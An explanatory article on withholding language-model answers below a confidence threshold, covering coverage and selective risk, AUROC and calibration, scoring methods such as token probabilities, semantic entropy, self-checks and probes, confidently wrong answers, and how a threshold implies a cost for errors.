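# Withholding language model answers below a confidence threshold: wrong answers, lost answers and the detection of misuse

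## What it means to withhold an answer below a threshold

A language model will answer almost any question, and some of its answers are wrong. In selective prediction, the system gives each answer a confidence score, which should be higher the more likely the answer is to be right. It returns answers that reach a set threshold and withholds the rest. This removes some wrong answers, but usually some right ones too, because real scores do not separate the two perfectly.

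Such a system has three parts: a model that answers, a scorer that rates the answer, and a rule that compares the rating with the threshold. The scorer can use the model's probabilities, the agreement between repeated answers or a separate checking program. Since the scorer and the rule are outside the model, an operator can change either without retraining it. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single model can then serve applications with different tolerances for error. Some systems, like the one in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026), score uncertainty and answer when the score is low. Reversing the sign turns that score into a confidence score without otherwise changing the system.

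When a model withholds an answer, the question can go to a person or a stronger system instead. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) deals with the automatic marking of short exam answers, where a human marker can take the cases in which the model has little confidence. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train models to decide whether to hand a question to a stronger system before they attempt an answer.

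### Ten answers and one threshold

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The right answers have confidence scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The wrong ones have scores of 0.90, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40. Without a threshold, the user sees all ten answers, and 40% of them are wrong.

At a threshold of 0.75, the system returns five answers, one of them wrong. Coverage, the share of questions for which the system returns an answer, is 50%. Selective risk, the share of returned answers that are wrong, is 20%. The system withholds three wrong answers and two right ones, the lost right answers, which had confidences of 0.70 and 0.60.

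| Threshold | Answers returned | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Lost right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2 |
| 0.91 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 4 |

In this example, a threshold of 0.60 withholds two wrong answers and keeps every right one. Any higher threshold also withholds right answers. A threshold high enough to remove the wrong answer at 0.90 also removes the right answers at 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. That is four of the six right answers, so a user who will tolerate no errors gets two replies to ten questions.

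Coverage and selective risk have to appear together, since either one alone is easy to improve. Zhang and colleagues imagine a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a talkative model that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the cautious model gives a wrong answer 0.05% of the time and the talkative one 8%, but the cautious model gives a right answer just under 5% of the time and the talkative one 72%. These figures don't show which model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, because the talkative model might also reach 99% if it returned only its most confident 5%. Even withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong answers a user sees, although on average it doesn't change the share of returned answers that are wrong.

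To judge the scores apart from any threshold, researchers usually report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answers at 0.95 and 0.92 score higher than all four wrong ones, which accounts for eight pairs. Those at 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70 score higher than every wrong answer except the one at 0.90, which adds nine. The right answer at 0.60 scores higher than two wrong ones. The total is 19 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten answers are too few for this measure. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a test of AI models on specialist medical questions, gives an AUROC only where a model has at least five right and five wrong answers.

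AUROC gives every misordered pair the same weight, but a wrong answer near the top of the ranking does more harm than one near the bottom because it is returned at almost every threshold. Another common measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, accounts for this by averaging the selective risk over every coverage level, from returning only the top answer to returning all of them. The area is 0.22 for the ten answers in the example and would be 0.11 if they were perfectly ordered. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites this average as a weighted count of errors, with more weight on errors that have higher scores. In the example, the single wrong answer at 0.90 contributes nearly two-thirds of the total.

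### Good ranking without good calibration, and the reverse

Everything so far depends only on the order of the scores, but calibration also depends on their values. In a calibrated system, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. With ten answers, it makes sense to check this in groups. The five highest-scoring answers average 0.88, and 80% of them are right. The five lowest average 0.57, and 40% of them are right, so the scores are too high in both groups.

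Squaring every score changes 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.40 to 0.16 but keeps the answers in the same order. AUROC is still 19/24, and a threshold of 0.5625 (0.75 squared) returns the same five answers as before. The two groups now average 0.78 and 0.34, much closer to their accuracies of 80% and 40%, so calibration has improved without making the filter any better. Halving the original scores instead leaves calibration poor, because the top five average 0.44 but are still right 80% of the time. AUROC again stays the same, but an operator who forgot to lower the threshold from 0.75 would return no answers.

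Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that many recalibration methods do little for selective prediction because they only stretch or squeeze the confidence scale, which rarely changes how answers rank. They compare real systems with a perfect ordering, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. At 50% coverage, a perfect ordering of the ten answers would give an error rate of zero, compared with the actual 20%. Closing that gap requires a score that ranks the wrong answer at 0.90 lower, which rescaling cannot do. At 80% coverage there is no gap, because only six of the ten answers are right and any eight returned must include at least two wrong ones.

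Calibration is still useful for estimating the number of errors. If the scores are true probabilities, an operator can do this without marking any answers, by subtracting each returned answer's score from 1 and adding up the results. One of the five answers above the threshold is wrong, and the estimate is 0.58 errors using the original scores, 2.79 using the halved scores and 1.08 using the squared scores.

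Both mismatches occur in practice. In the rheumatology tests, the model Microsoft-Decision-1 separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.811) but was badly overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy, was 0.331. A filter built on its confidence scores could still work well, as long as nobody read the scores as probabilities.

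Scores can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among answers. This happens if all ten answers score 0.6 and six of them are right. Yang and colleagues found a milder case in a small model trained to decide which mathematics problems to solve itself and which to hand over. It chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, very close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct. Attempting every problem would have been the correct decision 81.8% of the time, so the model's choices were slightly worse than that simple rule.

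### From bank checks to free text

The idea predates language models. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied machines that read characters on business documents such as checks. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject them. He treated recognition as a statistical problem with known distributions and derived the rule that gives the lowest error rate for any given rejection rate. Under this rule, the machine picks the most likely character but gives no answer if that character's probability is too low.

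Chow's second paper, from 1970, dealt with the trade-off between errors and rejections. Both papers are reprinted in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow wrote that the trade-off is "seldom one for one", because the machine also rejects some characters it would have read correctly. He showed that it worsens steadily as the threshold rises. About four in ten rejections with a probability just short of 0.6 prevent an error, compared with one in twenty just short of 0.95. He also proved that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection curve alone, without identifying the errors. This is the same arithmetic as adding up the shortfalls, and it likewise requires true probabilities.

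El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked which combinations of coverage and risk are achievable. They worked with an idealized case in which a perfect classifier exists and the learner has to find it from examples. If the learner has a finite list of candidate classifiers, it can guarantee zero errors and still answer a growing share of cases as it sees more examples. It answers only where every candidate that fits the examples agrees, rather than applying a threshold to a score. With an infinite list, the guarantee can become worthless. Even for simple linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed data on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject every case.

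Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) extended this approach to deep neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They added a threshold on a confidence score to trained image classifiers, arguing that the score needs only to rank the images sensibly and need not be a probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they reduced the error rate to 2% while still answering for almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses. The choice of score greatly affected the error rate. With one guess per image and answers for 60% of the images, thresholding the network's largest output gave an error rate of 10%, while a score based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network gave more than 20%.

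An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so its answer can be compared directly with the correct label, but a language model writes its answer in its own words. *MCQA-Eval* (2025), a paper on testing confidence scores, observes that a free-text answer seldom matches the reference answer exactly except on simple tasks. Human judgment remains the most reliable check. A cheaper method computes the similarity between the answer and the reference and counts the answer as correct if the similarity passes a cutoff. Any evaluation of the confidence threshold then depends on this second threshold.

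Another language model can also act as the judge. Zhang and colleagues use one judge to reward a model during training and a different one to evaluate it, so that the model cannot do well merely by exploiting the weaknesses of the judge it was trained with. Any judge may still mark a correct answer wrong, and one such mistake can change the results substantially in a small sample. Suppose the answer with 0.90 confidence was correct but worded differently from the reference. Selective risk at the 0.75 threshold then falls from 20% to zero, and AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.95, although the model, the confidence scores and the threshold are unchanged.

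### Abstention and refusal

A system can also decline for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If a user asks for the boiling point of a little-studied solvent and the scorer gives the model's answer 0.35, the system abstains, meaning it withholds the answer because it is probably wrong. Declining because of the harm an answer could cause is called refusal. A system asked how to make a nerve agent at home would refuse even if its answer scored 0.95, since a correct recipe is more dangerous than a wrong one.

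The literature does not keep "abstention" and "refusal" apart. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, including a harmful one. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes thresholding on confidence as "a form of refusal". The survey does separate the reasons for withholding an answer. In its framework, a system assesses whether the question is answerable, whether the model is confident in its response, and whether the request and the response fit human values. A complete failure on any one of these is enough to withhold the answer. Wen and colleagues add that fit with human values is hard to express as model confidence, which is a good reason to keep a separate word for withholding an answer on that ground.

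If a system says "I can't answer that" both when its confidence is low and when it judges a request harmful, users can't tell which reason applies. Someone whose question about a solvent goes unanswered because of low confidence should look in a handbook, supply more detail or try a stronger model, but may conclude that the subject is forbidden. A toxicologist whose legitimate question is wrongly judged harmful may conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, when explaining the purpose might have helped. A log that records only how often the message appeared also combines right answers withheld for low confidence with harmless requests mistaken for misuse, and lowering the confidence threshold does nothing for the harmless requests.

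## How a system scores its confidence in an answer

The earlier example supplied confidence scores for its ten answers, but a real system has to compute them. It can use the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, several answers to the same question, the model's reply when asked whether its answer is right, the model's internal activations, or the question alone.

Which of these signals a system can observe depends partly on who runs the model. Anyone who can query a model can collect its text, but probabilities are available only if the provider returns them, and activations only to someone who runs the model. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned probabilities and that Google's Gemini models stopped returning them with version 3.1 Pro, so that of the three families only OpenAI's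 GPT still did.

### Scores from word probabilities

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The likelihood of a whole answer *s*, with *N* tokens, to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x)$$

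Scorers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. They use either the sum itself or the average per token:

$$L_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x) \qquad L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N} L_{\text{sum}}$$

Neither requires an extra model call, because the model computes these probabilities anyway while it writes.

Multiplying the token probabilities gives longer answers lower scores. An answer of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a likelihood of 0.66. With eight such tokens the likelihood drops to 0.43, even though each token is just as probable. Averaging removes this difference, so both answers score 0.9 per token. But this isn't always an improvement, because averaging assumes that uncertainty doesn't depend on length, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty*. When a trivia question calls for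 a single name, a long answer may well be less likely to be right.

Kuhn and colleagues also describe a problem that neither version solves. A model may split its probability between two sentences that mean the same thing, such as "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Each sentence then looks uncertain, even though the model assigns a high probability to Paris being the capital.

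For short factual answers, a scorer can avoid much of this by looking only at the start of the answer, as Gabriel and Wang argue in *The First Token Knows* (2026). They skip punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:" and stop at the first token with real content. They take the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and measure how spread out they are:

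$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{100} p_j \log p_j$$

The score is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. But if the probability is split evenly between two names, the score is still 0.85, so a threshold of 0.8 would let through an answer with only a 50% probability.

Gabriel and Wang tested the first-token score on 2,000 factual questions with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for the agreement score (the share of ten further answers that matched the original in meaning) and 0.700 for the model's own stated confidence. The first-token score takes one generation per question, whereas the agreement score takes eleven plus a separate program to compare meanings. The first-token score's lead over agreement was statistically clear in only three of the six pairings of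 model and question set, so the safer conclusion is that it performs about as well. Gabriel and Wang didn't test long answers, where the first token may be an uninformative word such as "The".

In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) reports a much worse result for token probabilities in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, the average spread of the token probabilities was practically zero whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, a small Qwen model answered "D" with no measurable uncertainty, then gave D, A, B, D and C when sampled five times. These observations are hard to reconcile, because if "D" had a probability above 0.999, nearly every sample should have been D. The measurements may have used different prompts or settings, but until someone explains the gap, Mudgal's result is weak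 evidence against token scores in general.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A system can score its confidence from text alone by sampling several answers to the same question and checking how far they agree. A setting called temperature adds some randomness to the sampling. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, took five samples per prompt, extracted the final number or option letter from each, and returned the majority answer. They used the spread of the five answers as the score.

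Scoring confidence by agreement gave an AUROC of 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o reached only 0.643, but it made so few mistakes on the 130 prompts that this estimate is very rough. The kind of task mattered more than the model. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly when the prompt set a formal rule, such as writing a sentence without digits (0.963), but much less well on school mathematics (0.680) and multiple-choice questions (0.656).

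Counting matches is easy when the answer is a letter or a number. Free text needs a way to recognize that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and this is what semantic entropy adds. Kuhn and colleagues compute it in three steps. First the model produces several answers. Next, a smaller language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same cluster if each one implies the other, given the question. Finally, the scorer adds up the probability in each cluster *c* and computes the entropy across clusters:

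$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Merging the two Paris answers gives clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

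A system without access to probabilities can use the share of samples in each cluster instead. Suppose that, of five answers to a question about a solvent's boiling point, three say 82 °C in different words, one says 97 °C and one says 110 °C. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With logarithms to base 2, the large cluster contributes 0.6 × 0.737 = 0.442 and each small one contributes 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.464. The total entropy is 1.37 bits, or 0.95 with natural logarithms. Five answers that all differ would give the maximum, 2.32 bits. The system can turn the entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.41.

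Five samples can split in only seven ways:

| Split of five answers | Semantic entropy (bits) | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4-1 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 3-2 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 3-1-1 | 1.37 | 0.41 |
| 2-2-1 | 1.52 | 0.34 |
| 2-1-1-1 | 1.92 | 0.17 |
| 1-1-1-1-1 | 2.32 | 0 |

At any threshold between 0.70 and 1.00, the system returns only unanimous answers, so an operator has very little room to adjust it. Drawing more samples would allow finer adjustments but take more computation.

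Sampling accounts for most of that computation. Comparing five answers takes at most ten pairwise checks, and the model that Kuhn and colleagues used for these checks was small enough to run them with little compute. When they labeled 300 answers by hand for each of two question sets, the model was right about 93% of the time on one and 96% on the other. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method that avoids sampling when the system is in use. It computes semantic entropy from sampled answers to training questions, then trains a simple predictor to estimate it from the language model's activations during a single generation.

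### Asking the model whether it is right

A scorer can also show the model its own answer and ask for a verdict. In the version that Phalod tested in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a second prompt contains the question and the chosen answer and asks for one word, True or False. The scorer ignores the word itself and uses the probabilities behind it:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

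This takes one extra call, though a short one, and it works only where token probabilities are available.

Phalod's question was whether the extra call is worth making when likelihood is free. The test used five small open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, while TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. For the likelihood scores, Phalod computed the summed or averaged log-likelihood of each option and converted these into shares that add up to 1. The winning option's share was the confidence score. Qwen-7B, the model that gained most from checking itself, produced these results:

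| Question set | Score | AUROC | Coverage at 10% error | Coverage at 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Averaged likelihood | 0.555 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| ARC-Challenge | Summed likelihood | 0.753 | 0.334 | 0.679 |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-check | 0.886 | 0.463 | 0.666 |
| TruthfulQA | Averaged likelihood | 0.593 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| TruthfulQA | Summed likelihood | 0.742 | 0.118 | 0.351 |
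| TruthfulQA | Self-check | 0.667 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

On the science questions, an operator who accepts one wrong answer in ten could return less than 1% of the answers using averaged likelihood and 46% using the self-check. The gain is large, but averaged likelihood is a very poor baseline. Summed likelihood reaches 33% without a second call, and it does slightly better than the self-check if the operator accepts one wrong answer in five. This comparison is imperfect because summed likelihood sometimes picks a different option from the one the self-check rates.

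Averaging probably does so badly here because it makes confidence depend on the length of the options. For example, if a question has two options of two tokens each and the winner leads by 4 in summed log-likelihood, the averaged lead is 2 and the winner's share is 0.88. If both options have ten tokens, the same summed lead gives an averaged lead of 0.4 and a share of 0.60. With summed log-likelihood, the share is 0.98 in both cases.

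On TruthfulQA the self-check hardly helped. At a 10% error rate, summed likelihood could return 12% of Qwen-7B's answers, and the self-check 0.3%. The self-check made the scores worse for some of the other models. TinyLlama's AUROC fell from 0.562 with averaged likelihood to 0.363 with the self-check, so its wrong answers usually got higher scores than its right ones. Qwen-1.5B's AUROC was 0.620 or 0.548, depending on how Phalod worded the request. Phalod suggests that a self-check may catch a reasoning error more easily than a fluent falsehood, although the two question sets differ in too many ways to settle that. These models are small by late-2026 standards, and the exact figures are unlikely to carry over to larger ones.

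The other method is to ask the model to give, along with its answer, the probability from 0 to 100 that the answer is right. This stated confidence is popular because it uses only a few extra tokens and works with any model, but it has performed poorly with smaller and older models. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 ways of detecting wrong answers on 17 datasets, and stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58 for the model Llama-3.2-3B. One reason is that many models give nearly the same number every time. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), which tested five models on questions about tables, four had an average stated confidence between 95% and 99%, which leaves little room to rank their answers. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 89% and reached an AUROC of 0.812. Its AUROC fell to 0.507 when it was asked to judge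 its answers true or false instead.

Larger recent models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

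These figures are encouraging, but they don't guarantee a good filter. The Brier score rewards accuracy and calibration as well as ranking. A quarter of the questions were unanswerable by design, such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. A model that assigns 25% confidence to all of those gets credit for distinguishing question types, which is easier than distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones within a type.

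Hsiao found a change between model generations on a different task, in which a model judges whether a text meets some standard and states its confidence. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence worked better than token probabilities, the measure usually recommended until then, on the more subjective tasks, where human raters disagree. The result depended on the prompt, which warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and made it argue both sides before deciding. Older models lost some accuracy under this prompt, but newer ones did not. The comparison with token probabilities covers only four GPT models and measures agreement with human ratings, so it doesn't show that stated confidence is now the better score for factual answers.

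Newer models can still state a confidence that is far from their accuracy, as a study from October 2026 shows. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness with their writers, who were aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and most of the models tended to attribute it to an adult. In the basic version of the test, DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right with an average stated confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 got 94% right with an average stated confidence of 67%.

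Lee then checked whether each model was right more often when it stated higher confidence. Only Claude Fable 5 was, and the correlation was weak (0.12). GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no relationship, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o were somewhat more confident when they were wrong. A threshold on stated confidence would have been useless or harmful for these five models. But the task was very narrow, with only three texts repeated hundreds of times, so a negative correlation may just mean that a model was most confident about the one text it kept getting wrong. Lee also chose texts that run against stereotype, which makes confident mistakes likely.

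### Probes, and predictors that use only the question

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and predicts whether the answer is right. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training it requires questions for which someone has marked the model's answers right or wrong. After that, running it takes almost no computation.

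A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly before the model has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded activations at the moment a model finished processing the question. They trained linear probes on general trivia, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions better than the models' own stated predictions did. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for programming. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881. Longer prompts tend to mean harder tasks, so the probe might have relied on length, but prompt length alone reached only 0.657.

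A separate predictor needs no access to the language model's internals. In *Abstention is all you need* (2025), a predictor uses a numerical representation of the text to estimate whether the language model's answer is likely to be wrong, without calling the language model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) uses a second language model as the predictor. In one version, the second model receives the first model's name and the question, and outputs yes or no to predict whether the first model will answer correctly. Its training examples come from the first model's past successes and failures. If the predictor runs before the first model, the system avoids generating answers it would have withheld.

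A predictor that uses only the question gives every answer to that question the same score, even if the model names the right enzyme on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday. The predictor can still learn that the model tends to get questions about obscure enzymes wrong, which may be enough for many purposes.

Access to activations doesn't guarantee a better score. Li and colleagues grouped methods by the access they need and, for Llama-3.2-3B, found almost identical average AUROCs: 0.661 for methods that use only text, 0.665 for those that use probabilities and 0.659 for those that use activations. AUROCs varied far more among the methods that use activations, from 0.57 to 0.75. Scores also depend heavily on the task. When Llama-3.1-8B had to call software tools, a trained probe reached 0.93 and stated confidence 0.54. On summaries, no method exceeded 0.70 for any of the four main models.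 Methods that sample repeatedly consistently needed the most computation, and on question answering they improved the score little.

Results for the same score can also differ between studies. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.66 for Llama-3.2-3B across eight question-answering datasets in this comparison, but 0.884 for the same model on the TriviaQA quiz questions in the study described next. Some of Li and colleagues' datasets are multiple-choice or supply a passage to read, which may explain part of the gap. An AUROC from one paper is weak evidence of how well a score will do on a different set of questions.

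### Adding a correctness probe to entropy

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, March 2026) examines what happens when an operator relies on the spread of a model's outputs and wants a low error rate. The study tested models from four families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three question sets: TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and MedicalQA, which consists of medical exam questions with the answer options removed. It compared three scores based on spread (averaged likelihood, semantic entropy and a probe trained to estimate semantic entropy) with a probe trained on whether answers were right, and with a combination of that probe and one of the three scores.

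Which score worked better depended on the model, even on a single question set. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

All of these values look respectable, but they don't show how the scores fail among the answers ranked most confident. Many of Qwen3's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, meaning that every sample agreed, and a good number of them were wrong. No threshold can separate answers with identical scores. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are unanimous and nine of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that returns any answers returns all 60, with an error rate of 15%, and tightening it further to reduce errors would leave no answers. Phillips and colleagues saw this kind of limit with Ministral on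 the biomedical questions. Using the entropy-based scores alone, they could not get the error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly every answer.

The correctness probe gave different scores to answers that all had a semantic entropy of zero, and the wrong ones often got higher risk scores. Combining the two measures raised the AUROC on all three question sets and, in most cases, reduced errors at a given coverage. It also brought the actual error rate closer to the operator's target. The main exception was MedicalQA, the hardest set, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help to hit the target. Phillips and colleagues attribute this to the models' low accuracy on that set, which makes the probe harder to calibrate.

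The probe adds almost no computation, although a combination that includes semantic entropy still requires generating the samples. The larger burden is collecting the marked answers needed for training. The study trained the combination on the same examples as the probe, which may make the results look slightly better than they should, and it tested only short answers from small models.

### Answers that are confidently wrong

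Suppose a model learned a false date during training and gives it with a probability of 0.98 whenever the question comes up. The likelihood and first-token score are both high, and five samples all agree about 90% of the time. A self-check relies on the same faulty information, so it will probably mark the date as correct, and the stated confidence will probably be high too. These scores all measure some form of uncertainty, so an error the model makes with little uncertainty passes the threshold. Trained probes and question-only predictors can learn where such errors tend to occur, but only if their training examples include them.

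In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration that a model can be confidently wrong on questions it is able to answer. They selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again in a slightly different setting, for example as a request from a child working on a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They counted an error as confident if the model's confidence was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were confident, depending on the model and the confidence score, and this held for both token probability and semantic entropy.

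For Llama on TriviaQA, the confident errors in the two settings tested overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors, so they were not random noise. Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors than their base versions. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had at least 0.9. By design, the study excludes cases like the false date, where the model has never had the right answer, so it measures only part of the problem.

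TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, comes closer to such cases. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on these questions, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. Mudgal found an extreme example in Gemma3-1B, which gave the same wrong answers so consistently that its semantic entropy was close to zero on every dataset.

The problem persists in much newer models. In November 2026, Wu and Xiao tested questions whose answers depend on a definition the model hasn't been shown (*When Local Definitions Are Missing*). In one example, a contract uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. GPT-5.6-terra was asked whether a distributor must report a similar name that isn't on the list, and it answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it. Nothing in the clause it had been given suggested that the word had a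 special meaning.

For their main test, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong. When Wu and Xiao sampled ten more answers to each question it had missed, the model repeated the same wrong answer all ten times on 93 (41%). A filter that returned only unanimous answers would have let all 93 through. On the subset of questions where they compared scores, disagreement among samples and stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.62. For ordinary words with a new meaning, the figures were 0.56 and 0.46 respectively. A language model wrote the answer key. When two others checked 20 of these questions, both agreed with the key on 18, so a few of the apparent errors may be faults in the key.

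Supplying the missing definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%. Asking the model to write down its own understanding of the term first raised it only to 71%. The definition also seemed to improve the confidence scores. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that reports its own confidence, had an AUROC of 0.64 on the contract questions without a definition and 0.87 with a short explanation of the term. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two figures are based on different sets of errors.

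Another remedy is to query a different model as well. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that a single model can produce the same faulty program repeatedly, and that pooling several models greatly reduces this false agreement. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examines questions on which one model's samples agree, and finds that other models disagree more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. This suggests querying a second model even when the first model's samples agree, whereas some earlier systems did so only when the samples disagreed.

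Checking one model's answer against another's works best if the models get different questions wrong, but they often miss the same ones. In Wu and Xiao's test, DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed. If their errors had been independent, it would have missed 29%. When both models are wrong, the comparison helps only if they choose different wrong answers.

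## What each threshold costs in wrong answers and lost right ones

However good a confidence score is, an operator still has to choose the threshold, and the best choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. Returning it beats withholding it when this is above zero, which happens when

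$$p > t, \qquad t = \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Solving for *c* gives the penalty that a threshold implies:

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

| Cost of a wrong answer, in right answers | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 19 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

The implied penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 1. An operator who raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 is willing to lose 99 right answers, instead of nine, to avoid one wrong one.

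Papers write this rule on different scales. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give 1 − *t* points for a right answer and subtract *t* for a wrong one, which is the same rule with every number multiplied by 1 − *t*. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, follow Chow and set a penalty of 1 for an error and a smaller penalty for a withheld answer. On that scale, a threshold of *t* corresponds to a penalty of 1 − *t* for withholding.

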